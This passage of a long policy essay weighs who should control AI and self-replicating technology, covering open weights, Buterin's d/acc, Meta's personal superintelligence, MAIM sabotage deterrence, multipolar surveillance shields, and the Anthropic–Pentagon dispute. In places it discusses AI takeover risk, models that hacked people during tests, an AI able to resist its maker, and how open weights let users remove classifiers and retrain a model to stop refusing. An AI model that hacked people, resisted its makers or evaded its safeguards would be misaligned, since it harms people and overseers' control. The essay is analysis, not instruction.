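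The analogy with software has limits. A programmer can often fix a program by replacing the faulty line, but faults in an AI model are spread across billions of numbers, so they take longer to find and the repairs are less reliable. The maker also cannot force people to install a repaired version, so an attacker can keep using the old one. Sometimes the danger comes from something the model does well, such as planning a cyberattack, and there is no fault to repair.

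Critics of open weights would rather give selected researchers closer access to closed models. This would provide some of the benefit of outside testing. But the company would choose the researchers, so this access would do little about the imbalance that worried Howard.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has developed the most careful version of the argument. He takes misuse more seriously than Howard did. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he complained that too many plans to save the world rely on giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping that they use it wisely. He feared that AI would let a five-person board keep tight control of a whole country.

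He also asked his social media followers whether, if advanced AI had to be restricted, they would prefer a single body to have it ten years before anyone else or a ten-year delay for everyone. He ran nine polls, varying the platform and the proposed monopolist (a company, a government or an international body). Delay won all nine, seven by at least two to one. The samples were small and made up of Buterin's followers. The result also supports individual control less than it may seem to, because the popular option was that nobody should have the technology yet.

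Buterin's own programme, defensive acceleration or d/acc, aims to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and to choose ones that people can use without depending on a central authority. He thinks geography shows why this matters. Switzerland could leave so much power to its cantons partly because mountains make it hard to invade, while free government did much worse on the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy. Defensive technology could give people everywhere the kind of protection that mountains gave the Swiss.

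He divides the work into four fields:

- Physical defence includes local supplies of food, power and communications that would survive a war.
- Biological defence includes air filters, rapid tests and vaccines that many laboratories could make.
- Cyber defence includes secure hardware and programs with mathematical proofs that they work as intended.
- Information defence helps people recognise scams and falsehoods. One example is Community Notes, which shows a correction on a social media post only if users who normally disagree both find it helpful.

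In *d/acc* (2025) Buterin imagines a new virus appearing in 2042. People update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most buildings already filter their air, and about 60% of people wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Together these measures end the outbreak within two months without anyone ordering a lockdown. The example illustrates what he means by a defence that is open to all, but it doesn't show that real defences could work this well.

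Buterin rejects decentralisation without defence. If attacking is easier than defending, he argues, a world of many equal holders constantly risks catastrophe, and somebody may offer to protect everyone else and then stay in charge permanently. Handing out a dangerous technology could therefore lead to the monopoly it was supposed to prevent.

He also rejects defence without decentralisation, and cites a version of Bostrom's panopticon as the extreme case. The central body may be the source of the danger, or it may be wrong. During the Covid pandemic, for example, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

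Critics told Buterin that his defences would take decades to build, but superintelligence might arrive within a few years. He found this the most compelling objection to his first essay and answered it with two proposals.

The first is legal liability for the people who use, host or build AI that causes harm. He would also consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

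The second proposal, for use only if liability proved too weak, is a way to pause AI. Every industrial AI chip would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep working, while consumer devices would be exempt. The signatures would apply to all the chips at once, so the three bodies could not keep only a favoured army's chips running. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now.

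These proposals make d/acc less individualist than its reputation suggests. In an emergency, three public bodies would hold the power to stop everyone. Buterin also doubts that many competing superintelligences would stay in balance on their own. The leading program's share of the Ethereum network fell from above 70% to below 45% only because developers worked for years to keep any one program from running most of it. An AI that improved itself could pull ahead much faster.

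### The right to use and the ability to change

Buterin returned to the subject in his December 2025 essay "Balance of power", on why control can concentrate even while products spread. Selling a product used to spread some knowledge of how to make it, because buyers could take it apart. Many modern products let customers use them but not modify or control them, so a single company can decide what a device does even when billions of people own one.

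His remedy is to require more diffusion by law or contract. He gives several examples:

- The European Union requires many devices to use the same USB-C charging port, so a company cannot lock customers in with its own connector.
- China has made foreign companies share technology with local firms as the price of entering its market.
- Bans on non-compete agreements let employees take what they have learned to a rival.
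- "Copyleft" software licences let anyone build on shared code, provided that they share their own additions when they distribute the result.

He also supports making products that connect to a dominant company's platform without its permission. In 2023 he had already suggested banning the most advanced AI research and requiring every model that remained legal to be open source.

These measures spread different things. A common charging port makes it easier to switch phones but doesn't help anyone make one. Employees who change jobs take know-how with them, though mostly to other companies. China's policy created strong rivals to Western firms without giving ordinary Chinese people much control over the technology. Only copyleft gives anyone who wants it the power to alter a product.

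All four also need someone able to enforce them, and a government that can make the largest AI company publish its best model is already very powerful. When the product is dangerous, a law that breaks up a monopoly also gives the technology to people who would misuse it. Buterin accepts this, which is why he wants defences to spread as well.

### A personal superintelligence for everyone

AI companies have adopted some of the same language. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that superintelligence should become cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. The following month, Zuckerberg promised in Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone". He contrasted this with companies that he said wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole. He added that Meta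 would have to be careful about which models it made open source.

Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026 goes further and treats a balance of power as the foundation of safety. He argues that because people's values conflict, no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he suggests, that person would win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, the better case would win more often than it does today. Likewise, he expects that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems.

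The lawyer example works because a court has a judge, fixed rules and a chance for both sides to speak. An attacker with a new pathogen needs to succeed only once, and the victims' personal agents cannot make them immune. Zuckerberg would respond by controlling the physical production of harmful materials, speeding up the approval of new medicines, and making sure the police and the military have more computing power than criminals. He would also give the government access to new models during training.

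This can be consistent with the rest of his case, which calls for a balance that favours individuals over institutions. A government could be much stronger than any one criminal and still be weaker than all its citizens together. For that to hold, the citizens would have to be able to act together and control the computing power.

The products that Meta announced on the day of the essay gave people less than that. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported that a small model, Muse Glimmer, had a permissive licence and could run on a personal computer. Developers could use the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 through Meta's service. Meta also promised to open the weights of a version of Spark in the following weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* notes that even Glimmer's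 users, who could download and alter the model, did not get everything that went into making it.

| Who | Use | Copy or alter | Set the rules | Stop others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a hosted model | Yes, on the company's terms | No | No | No |
| Person who downloads open weights | Yes, on their own hardware | Yes, but they could not train it again from scratch | For their own copy | No |
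| Company that trained the model | Yes, including unreleased versions | Yes | For its own service | Can cut off customers, but not downloaded copies |

Other companies restricted their strongest models even more tightly. Platformer reported in August that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol first to selected people working in cyber defence, and that Anthropic had done something similar with its Mythos model. These models had hacked people and organisations during routine tests, which gave the companies a reason to limit access. But for a time the public couldn't use the models and had no say in who could.

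Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, shares Zuckerberg's goal but doubts that Meta's plan would achieve it. He objects that spreading power evenly among a system's users does not give them control over the system itself (summarised in Shimabukuro, 2026). If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licence, Meta can still change or withdraw them all. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path would end in people's "replacement and disempowerment", and called on governments to pause the development of advanced AI.

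Zuckerberg has partial answers. He promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's data, and says that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models. Privacy is valuable, but a company can switch off an agent without reading its owner's messages. The directors oversee a company that Zuckerberg acknowledges he controls. Meta also has commercial reasons for its position. It has struggled to keep up with rivals that sell closed models, and giving models away is one way to compete. It makes nearly all its money from advertising, and an agent that knows everything about its owner would be very useful to advertisers. The essay never mentions advertising, as the marketing news site PPC Land noticed.

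### The comparison with guns

Some supporters compare personal AI to private firearms. They argue that a gun lets a weak person resist a strong one, so criminals have to reckon with armed victims and governments find an armed population harder to rule. They believe AI in everyone's hands would protect people in the same way, and that taking it away would leave them at the mercy of whoever kept it.

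The alignment researcher Seth Herd objects that this gun "can turn into a nuke". A rifle doesn't grow more powerful while its owner keeps it, and it can kill only so many people before somebody stops the shooter, whereas self-reproducing technology can grow. If every household received a tonne of machinery that could double monthly, a family that secretly used all of it to make more machinery would have about a million tonnes after 20 months, while neighbours who had used theirs to make furniture would still have one. Platformer makes a similar point with the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*. The ruling family tamed them more or less successfully, but nobody suggested giving everyone a dragon to make people safer.

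One reply is that the family would run short of land or electricity long before then, and the neighbours would notice. This is a good answer for factories, but it is weaker for software, which can spread to other people's computers, and weakest for a pathogen, which gets its materials from the people it infects. Howard and Zuckerberg would both propose guarding the physical steps, such as making DNA, and leaving the AI in people's hands. That could work if there are only a few such steps and every country guards them.

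Another reply is to give people a version that cannot turn into a nuclear weapon. Somebody would have to decide which abilities to remove, and would probably keep the complete version. This may be sensible, but it gives up the claim that individuals can protect themselves from whoever makes the technology.

AI also differs from guns in a way that makes it a weaker protection against tyranny. A company can disable a hosted agent at any moment, and a government can order it to, whereas a gunmaker cannot disable a rifle after selling it. Dissidents might lose their agents when they most need them. Open weights on a home computer are much more like a gun in this respect, but they are also the form of AI that is hardest to keep from people who would misuse it. Making personal AI easier to shut down for safety also makes it a weaker check on those in power.

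Herd's objection applies to only some kinds of self-reproducing technology, and most strongly to those that would let one holder do enormous damage before anyone else had time to respond.

### Equal models and unequal computing power

Two people with the same model are far from equal if one can run many more copies of it. Both sides in a lawsuit might have the same superintelligent lawyer, but one of them could afford ten thousand copies working on the case for a month. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, with an auction for anyone who wants more computing power. An auction directs capacity to whoever will pay most, which often means a company or a government, though he says it will go to whatever people collectively find most valuable.

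Supporters of individual control can answer, first, that each extra copy may add less than the last. The ten-thousandth lawyer probably won't find anything that the first hundred missed. This seems right for a lawsuit, but less so for work that divides easily, such as searching millions of programs for weaknesses or running many factories.

Computing power also gets cheaper. If Buterin is right that a laptop can eventually do what a supercomputer did five years earlier, ordinary people will not stay far behind in absolute terms. But an industrial leader that doubled its capacity every year would have 32 times as much after five years.

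Governments could give each person an equal share of computing power as well as an equal model. Altman suggested a similar idea in 2024, which he called "universal basic compute". But poor people might sell their shares, and whoever ran the data centres could still cut people off.

The best answer is probably that individuals can combine. If a company has ten thousand times as much computing power as one person, a hundred thousand such people together have ten times as much as the company. To estimate how far this protects them, suppose that a group's strength is its computing power multiplied by how efficiently its AI uses it, and that everyone outside one leading laboratory cooperates perfectly. If the laboratory has a share *f* of the world's computing power and its AI is *q* times as efficient as everyone else's, it equals the rest of the world when *qf* = 1 − *f*, or *f* = 1/(*q* + 1).

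| How many times as efficient the leader's AI is | Share of the world's computing power at which it equals everyone else |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 100 | about 1% |

The last row is alarming because Zuckerberg himself thinks an AI able to improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each gigawatt of power. He recognises that such a system, running on a fraction of the world's computers, could outweigh everybody else combined. The true threshold would be lower, because real people would not cooperate perfectly.

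His solution is for Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies to build a huge amount of computing capacity. They would spend enough of it on self-improvement to keep up with one another, and commit the large majority to people's own goals. This would work only if a handful of companies kept that commitment even when breaking it might make one of them dominant. People would therefore have to rely on the companies' promises, which individual control was supposed to prevent.

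### Sharing each generation before building the next

A more gradual plan, put forward in 2026 as a way to preserve civil liberties, would make it harder for the leader to break such a promise. Its aim is to spread AI among many people. This is different from putting an elected government in charge of one superintelligence, which could let a majority force its wishes on everyone else. The plan has three steps:

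1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is capable but well short of superintelligent.
2. Build a slightly better generation, not so much better that its makers could defeat all the existing assistants combined.
3. Give everyone the new generation, then return to the second step.

A developer that kept the new generation to itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world and expect to lose. By the calculation above, a laboratory with 10% of the world's computing power could never safely build a generation nine times as efficient as the one people already had, and a laboratory with half could not safely build any improvement. The plan therefore has to limit both how much computing power each developer controls and how fast AI improves.

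The gradual approach would also need a binding international agreement to keep progress slow and forbid AI systems from building their own successors. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips, and other countries would need a way to shut down a developer that broke the rules, perhaps a remote switch on every data centre. Its author would prefer a treaty to pause AI development, which would be no harder to enforce, and gives the gradual approach perhaps a 1–10% chance of working.

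Even if the plan worked, it would do little to stop misuse. If attack is easier than defence, one person with an assistant could still do catastrophic damage. The plan could be amended to require a search for the most destructive uses of each generation before its release, and a delay until defences are ready. That would make it resemble d/acc, but it would also give somebody the power to delay a release, and they could use the delay to get ahead.

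Two other problems would remain. Many superintelligent agents with conflicting aims might threaten one another and carry out the threats, with terrible results. Personal assistants would also protect only those who have them, which would leave out farmed animals and any AI systems that turned out to be able to suffer.

The body that enforced this plan's agreement would need many of the powers that the 1946 planners wanted for their atomic authority, including the power to inspect and to stop violators. It would control how fast the technology advanced and make sure that nobody kept a new generation to themselves, but it would not decide what people did with their assistants.

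## The case for dividing it among bodies that check one another

Control by a public authority works only if people can trust that authority, and individual control works only if people can survive what others do with the technology. Supporters of divided control would give self-reproducing technology to several bodies, each strong enough to resist the others but not to rule them. They don't need to find a trustworthy holder, because they expect each body to restrain the rest out of self-interest.

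### Madison and Deudney on divided power

James Madison gave the classic version of this argument in Federalist No. 51, a 1788 essay written to win support for the US Constitution. He argued that a government must be able to control the people it governs and must also be obliged to control itself. He saw elections as the main safeguard and proposed, as a further one, that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Each branch of government would have legal means to resist the others, and its officials would have personal motives to use them. For example, a president can veto a bill that would reduce the president's own power, and has good reason to. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he defended splitting it into two houses. The division of power between the national government and the states added further protection.

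The political scientist Daniel Deudney extended this reasoning to relations between states in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that people are in danger both under anarchy, where nobody restrains their neighbours, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains their ruler. How much anarchy they can survive depends on how much violence others can do to them, and how quickly. A medieval kingdom could safely ignore a hostile ruler on another continent, but no country can safely ignore one with nuclear missiles. As weapons improve, anarchy becomes dangerous over larger areas, and eventually the whole planet. Deudney does not conclude that the world needs a single ruler, because a ruler with the same weapons would also be frightening.

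He looks instead for arrangements whose members restrain one another, which he calls "negarchy". His main example is the United States before the Civil War, where the states kept their own militias and shared a central government with a small army and limited powers. This kept the states from fighting one another for more than seventy years without giving the central government enough power to dominate them. Then the union broke apart in a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The arrangement had also protected slavery, because the limits that stopped the national government from dominating the states also stopped it from freeing the people some states enslaved. Such a system protects its members, but it protects other people only if a member takes their side.

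### The two traps in "Gaming the Future"

Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller apply the same idea to advanced technology in their book *Gaming the Future*. Its chapter on weapons, the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, describes two traps.

They call one of them "small kills all", which is much the same danger as Bostrom's black ball in the hands of individuals. People may soon be able to afford to print dangerous DNA at home, and molecular manufacturing could eventually turn ordinary materials into weapons.

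The other trap is civilisational suicide through a single point of failure. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller share Hanson's worry that a world government could destroy everyone in one bad period, and Bostrom's worry that it would attract anyone who wanted to rule. They add that a world government would be made up of individuals too, so malicious ones could use its organisation to extend their reach, and good leaders would become targets for extortion. States might also attack to stop it from forming, however well it was designed.

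### How a multipolar active shield would work

Their way between the traps is an active shield with many owners. Drexler's original idea was an automated defence against hostile replicators, something like an immune system. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller want the shield to be multipolar as well, so that no owner can turn it on the rest. It would work in four steps:

1. Sensors everywhere record how people use dangerous technologies, and keep the recordings encrypted.
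2. Software checks the encrypted data for activities on an agreed list, and reveals something only when it finds a match.
3. Machines under the shield's control stop the dangerous activity, by force if necessary.
4. Each component also watches the others. If one breaks the rules, the rest combine to shut it down.

The monitoring would have to be extremely thorough because the equipment for making a new pathogen or a molecular machine is small and, unlike uranium, has many innocent uses. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller admit that homes may not stay private. They compare the shield to a dog trained to sniff for bombs, which reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about a suitcase. Existing cryptography can do some of this. For example, a program can search encrypted images for a suspect's face and report only whether it found a match.

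Making sure that nobody secretly reads the data is much harder, because the other components can detect when one of them uses force, but a leak may leave nothing to detect. The system therefore has to hide the data from everyone, including its own operators, and prove that it is doing so.

Somebody also has to list the dangerous activities, and people will disagree about what belongs on the list. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller would let a wide, open community of experts decide, and they expect researchers to simulate molecular weapons well before anyone can build them. The sensors are another weak point, because a shield that acts automatically could attack an innocent laboratory on false evidence, and whoever controls enough sensors could supply that evidence.

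For enforcement, they want all parties to see and test the rules in advance, then switch on their parts of the shield at the same time. They suggest starting much smaller, by requiring every drone able to kill to carry a recorder and its owner to publish the footage after a delay. The delay could be as long as twenty years at first, since governments could later agree to shorten it.

The multipolar shield would subject people to about as much surveillance as Bostrom's panopticon, but it would be harder to turn against the public. That would require capturing many of its components at once, whereas a single captured agency could misuse a central system.

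### Who switches it on first

Rivals would have to trust one another to switch on every part at the same time, before they have the system that is supposed to make trust unnecessary. If one country could deploy a working shield alone, it could watch and disarm all the others, so each country would have a reason to deploy early or to attack a rival that seemed about to. Foresight Institute's chapter says, "We have no simple answer to this problem."

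Duettmann, Peterson and Miller also admit a "great fear" that a shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. Any power able to build a shield that respects privacy could build one that doesn't, and the United States and China would have to give up a great deal of military strength to join a balanced system. They give the discouraging example of ThinThread, a prototype developed by officials at the US National Security Agency that would have decrypted a person's data only after a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections. Drexler had a related worry about shields, predicting that new technology would make terrorism easy to suppress and that the real struggle would be to keep the same power from suppressing much else (quoted in Lewis 2009).

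Duettmann, Peterson and Miller would build the shield anyway, because they expect automated surveillance and robotic policing to arrive regardless, probably with no internal controls. This is a reasonable argument for working on the cryptography now, but a weaker one for deployment, since a half-finished shield might give its first owner most of the surveillance and few of the restraints. They hope that trade and mutual defence pacts will keep power spread out until rivals can deploy together.

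### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states could also restrain one another without a shared system, by being able to wreck each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

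They argue that a state would have good reason to stop a rival that came close to building superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The state could begin by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt the model's training, openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Knowing this, neither side would try for a monopoly.

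Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default, because AI projects are so hard to protect. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies and hackers could still get in. They reject a voluntary pause because nobody could verify it. They also reject a national project to win a monopoly, because China would not wait for it to succeed.

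The comparison with nuclear deterrence makes MAIM look better than it is in one important way. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, relying on its spies' guesses about what a project will become. No single event marks the moment to act. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear fully autonomous AI research, rather than research in which AI assists people, but the change from one to the other may be gradual. A rival would have to decide how little human involvement was too little, and might have only months to do so. In an example Hendrycks and colleagues give, automated research that sped up progress tenfold would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

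Sabotage may also gain less time than its proponents hope. An attacker can destroy a building, but copies of the model may survive elsewhere, and the researchers still know what they learned. The attacker would have to keep striking, and each strike could start a war. A government might decide that coming second in AI was better than bombing a nuclear-armed country, and if its rival expected this, the threat of sabotage would not deter the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that cyberattacks would probably be enough. That may be true today, but the leading country would have the best AI for finding and repairing its own weaknesses, so other countries could lose the ability to sabotage it as its lead grew.

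MAIM's proponents recognise that it would need upkeep. They want the powers to agree on what each kind of attack means, put large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors check which ones only run ordinary consumer services. They also want an understanding that data centres won't be fortified, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002. With these additions, MAIM looks less like a balance that arises on its own and more like arms control backed by a threat of sabotage, which is probably a better idea.

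MAIM is designed for large, visible AI projects run by a few great powers. It would do little to stop a small group with an engineered pathogen, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose separate measures to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. MAIM also leaves each government with as much power over its own people as before.

### Dividing power inside one country

On this domestic problem, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that law treats AI as a tool or a product even though some systems already make decisions that shape people's lives, such as screening job applicants and approving loans, with little human involvement. It proposes treating these systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and businesses. The classification is based on what the systems do and does not make them persons.

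They then trace five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over what people can know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They want to notice when one actor gains too much power, and to build a federal system of checks among all four. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, because other countries may lack institutions that can divide power.

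Tracking several kinds of power is useful, because a company could dominate what people know long before it had any physical force. Counting AI as a separate actor is less convincing. By Madison's standard, a check needs its own means of resistance and its own motive to use them. A model that its maker can retrain or switch off has neither securely, so it mostly adds to its maker's power. If a model could resist its maker, it would be a real check, but nobody would have a reliable check on the model. For now, the companies that make AI are better candidates than their models for restraining a government.

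### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether one of these companies could do it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI had made possible.

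The Pentagon did not want any supplier to have a say over its lawful operations. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it.

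The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument on its side. Voters choose the government and nobody elected Anthropic, so it seems wrong for the company to decide how the country may defend itself. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, adds the practical point that a military cannot plan properly if the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses of it. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to particular operations and that the Pentagon could replace it, and it offered to help with the change.

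Two federal courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from someone else.

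On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read this law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it failed to work, whatever their motive. Anthropic had no hidden switch inside the Pentagon's systems, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between obeying and being labelled a threat.

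The appeals ruling did not overturn Lin's. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse thought the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

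Anthropic had a motive to resist but little power to do so. Its two restrictions existed only in a contract. It could not see how the military used Claude, and it had no technical way to block a forbidden use. Its limited leverage came from the quality of its product. Officials kept negotiating after the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. That leverage shrinks once a competitor offers a comparable product on easier terms.

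The government had much stronger means. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, so it stayed in force for more than five months before the court ruled.

A single company can therefore publicly refuse to take part in something, but it probably can't stop a determined government from doing it. Several leading companies could stop it if they all refused. That would give them a veto over an elected government, which is the outcome Hegseth objected to, and they might not always use it for purposes as widely supported as preventing mass surveillance.

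### When the checkers merge, collude or fall behind

Separate checkers are valuable because they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose three bodies decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of approving an abuse and a 10% chance of blocking a legitimate use.

| Who must approve | Chance of allowing an abuse | Chance of blocking a legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 10% | 10% |
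| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | about 27% |

Unanimity prevents nearly every abuse, but it would also block more than a quarter of legitimate responses, which could be disastrous while a pathogen was spreading. A majority rule would allow fewer abuses than a single body and block fewer legitimate responses. If the three bodies always decide alike, these gains disappear and all three rows show 10%.

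Bodies can merge in this sense without changing their legal form. Madison expected Congress and the president to defend their own institutions, but political parties soon gave them a common interest. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that American government has strong checks mainly when different parties control its branches. Companies can lose their independence in a similar way. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act as he threatened, Anthropic would have remained a private company, but the government would have set the terms on which it used Anthropic's model.

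Automated checkers can lose their independence by accident. If every component of a shield runs the same AI model, an attacker who finds a flaw in that model can defeat the whole shield. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller want the parties to agree on one open set of rules, so a mistake in the rules would also be a single point of failure. A shield would therefore need several independently built programs, as Ethereum has, even though that would make it more expensive and its parts more likely to disagree.

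Bodies that check one another can also stay separate and cooperate against everyone else. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller cite the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 as a balance among many powers that lasted for centuries before it collapsed. During that time, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves until nothing was left of it. Sharing the territory preserved the balance among the three because each could expand without the others getting too far ahead. A few holders of self-reproducing technology might strike a similar bargain over land, energy and materials that belong to other people.

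Finally, checks can fail because one body outgrows the rest. If one of five equal bodies doubles twice while the others stay the same size, it equals the other four combined. With seventeen bodies, it would have to double four times. Adding twelve bodies therefore delays the danger by only two doublings, which is two years if machinery doubles annually and two months if it doubles monthly. The others can grow in response, and whether that preserves a balance depends on how fast each body can grow and how long the others take to notice.

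The bodies holding the technology could instead agree to limit growth, allow inspections, and promise to act together against any member that cheated. This would restore some of the central authority they had hoped to avoid, though it would be weaker and own no machines of its own. Having more members would make it harder for any one of them to take over, but each new member would be another holder that might misuse the technology.

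## The case for wide use with restricted making

Most people who want the products of self-reproducing technology don't need to copy the technology. People with diabetes, for example, get insulin without owning the bacteria that produce it. Supporters of wide use with restricted making would extend this arrangement to AI and automated factories. Everyone could use them, but only a few could copy them, alter them or remove their limits. Giving another person a limited version should be much less dangerous than giving them the complete one.

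### Drexler's limited assemblers

Drexler set out an early, detailed version of this idea in *Engines of Creation*. He supposed that some "leading force", probably an organisation under one or more governments, would build assemblers first. Dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than the systems that could stop them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The leading force would therefore need to contain the technology while it worked on defences.

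Drexler thought accidents would be fairly easy to prevent. Designers could give a replicator a counter that stopped it after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. He worried more about theft because thieves, unlike simple replicators, are intelligent. He proposed handing out a safe version, so that people would have less reason to steal the dangerous one or develop their own.

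He called the safe version a limited assembler. It would make only what its designers had programmed, and reprogramming it would take special tools that only assemblers could build. It would copy itself a fixed number of times or not at all. A family could use such machines to make all the houses, cars and computers it wanted, but not a nuclear weapon or a dangerous replicator, because none of the machines would have the instructions.

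The limit on copying would have to be low. If a counter stopped the copying after thirty rounds of doubling, one machine would still become more than a billion. Even if those machines could make nothing more dangerous than drones, they could equip an army.

### Sealed laboratories

Limited assemblers would not be enough for scientists and engineers, who need to build things that nobody has approved yet. Drexler proposed the sealed assembler laboratory for them, a device about the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer. The user sees a picture of atoms on the screen and moves a simulated arm to join them. Inside the device, a real arm makes the same movements with real atoms, in a space no wider than a human hair.

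Several layers surround this space. From the outside in, they are:

1. sensors that detect any attempt to open or pierce the device
2. a thick shell of diamond composite
3. heat insulation
4. a charge of metal and oxidiser that burns in a fraction of a second
5. a smaller shell and a further layer of sensors.

If any of the sensors detects a breach, the charge destroys everything in the work space and the diamond shell contains the pressure.

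A user could build a voracious replicator inside the laboratory, study it and send the design to other hobbyists, but could not take the replicator out. An invention would have to pass a public safety review before it could be used outside. Limited assemblers could then make it for everyone. Drexler also wanted the public to use the laboratories for mock battles between replicators and prototype active shields, which would speed up work on defences.

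The seal keeps objects in but lets information out, which seems a serious weakness. Someone who perfected a deadly replicator in a sealed laboratory would need only one unrestricted assembler to build it outside. Millions of people could therefore learn to design weapons in sealed laboratories, and everyone's safety would depend on none of them getting such an assembler.

Drexler expected other groups to get those tools eventually. He suggested destroying the records of how the leading force built its first assemblers, but he called all of these measures "delaying tactics", meant to give people time to build active shields. He thought only universal policing "on a totalitarian scale" could stop independent development indefinitely, and that it would be about as dangerous as the problem it solved.

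### Access through a provider

AI companies already sell something like a limited assembler. They keep the model's weights on their own computers and can refuse customers' requests. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public got Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, while a few trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work.

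Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. It also uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block the model from answering if they detect something dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. It likewise started with a very broad block on biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* estimates that waiting for a more precise block would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company later rewrote the rules with advice from inside and outside experts.

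Open weights remove this kind of control because anyone with the files can run the model without the classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing.

| Arrangement | Who can use it | Who can copy or alter it | Who sets the rules | Who can stop others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited assembler | Everyone, for approved products | The leading force | The leading force, after public review | The leading force, but only by withholding new machines |
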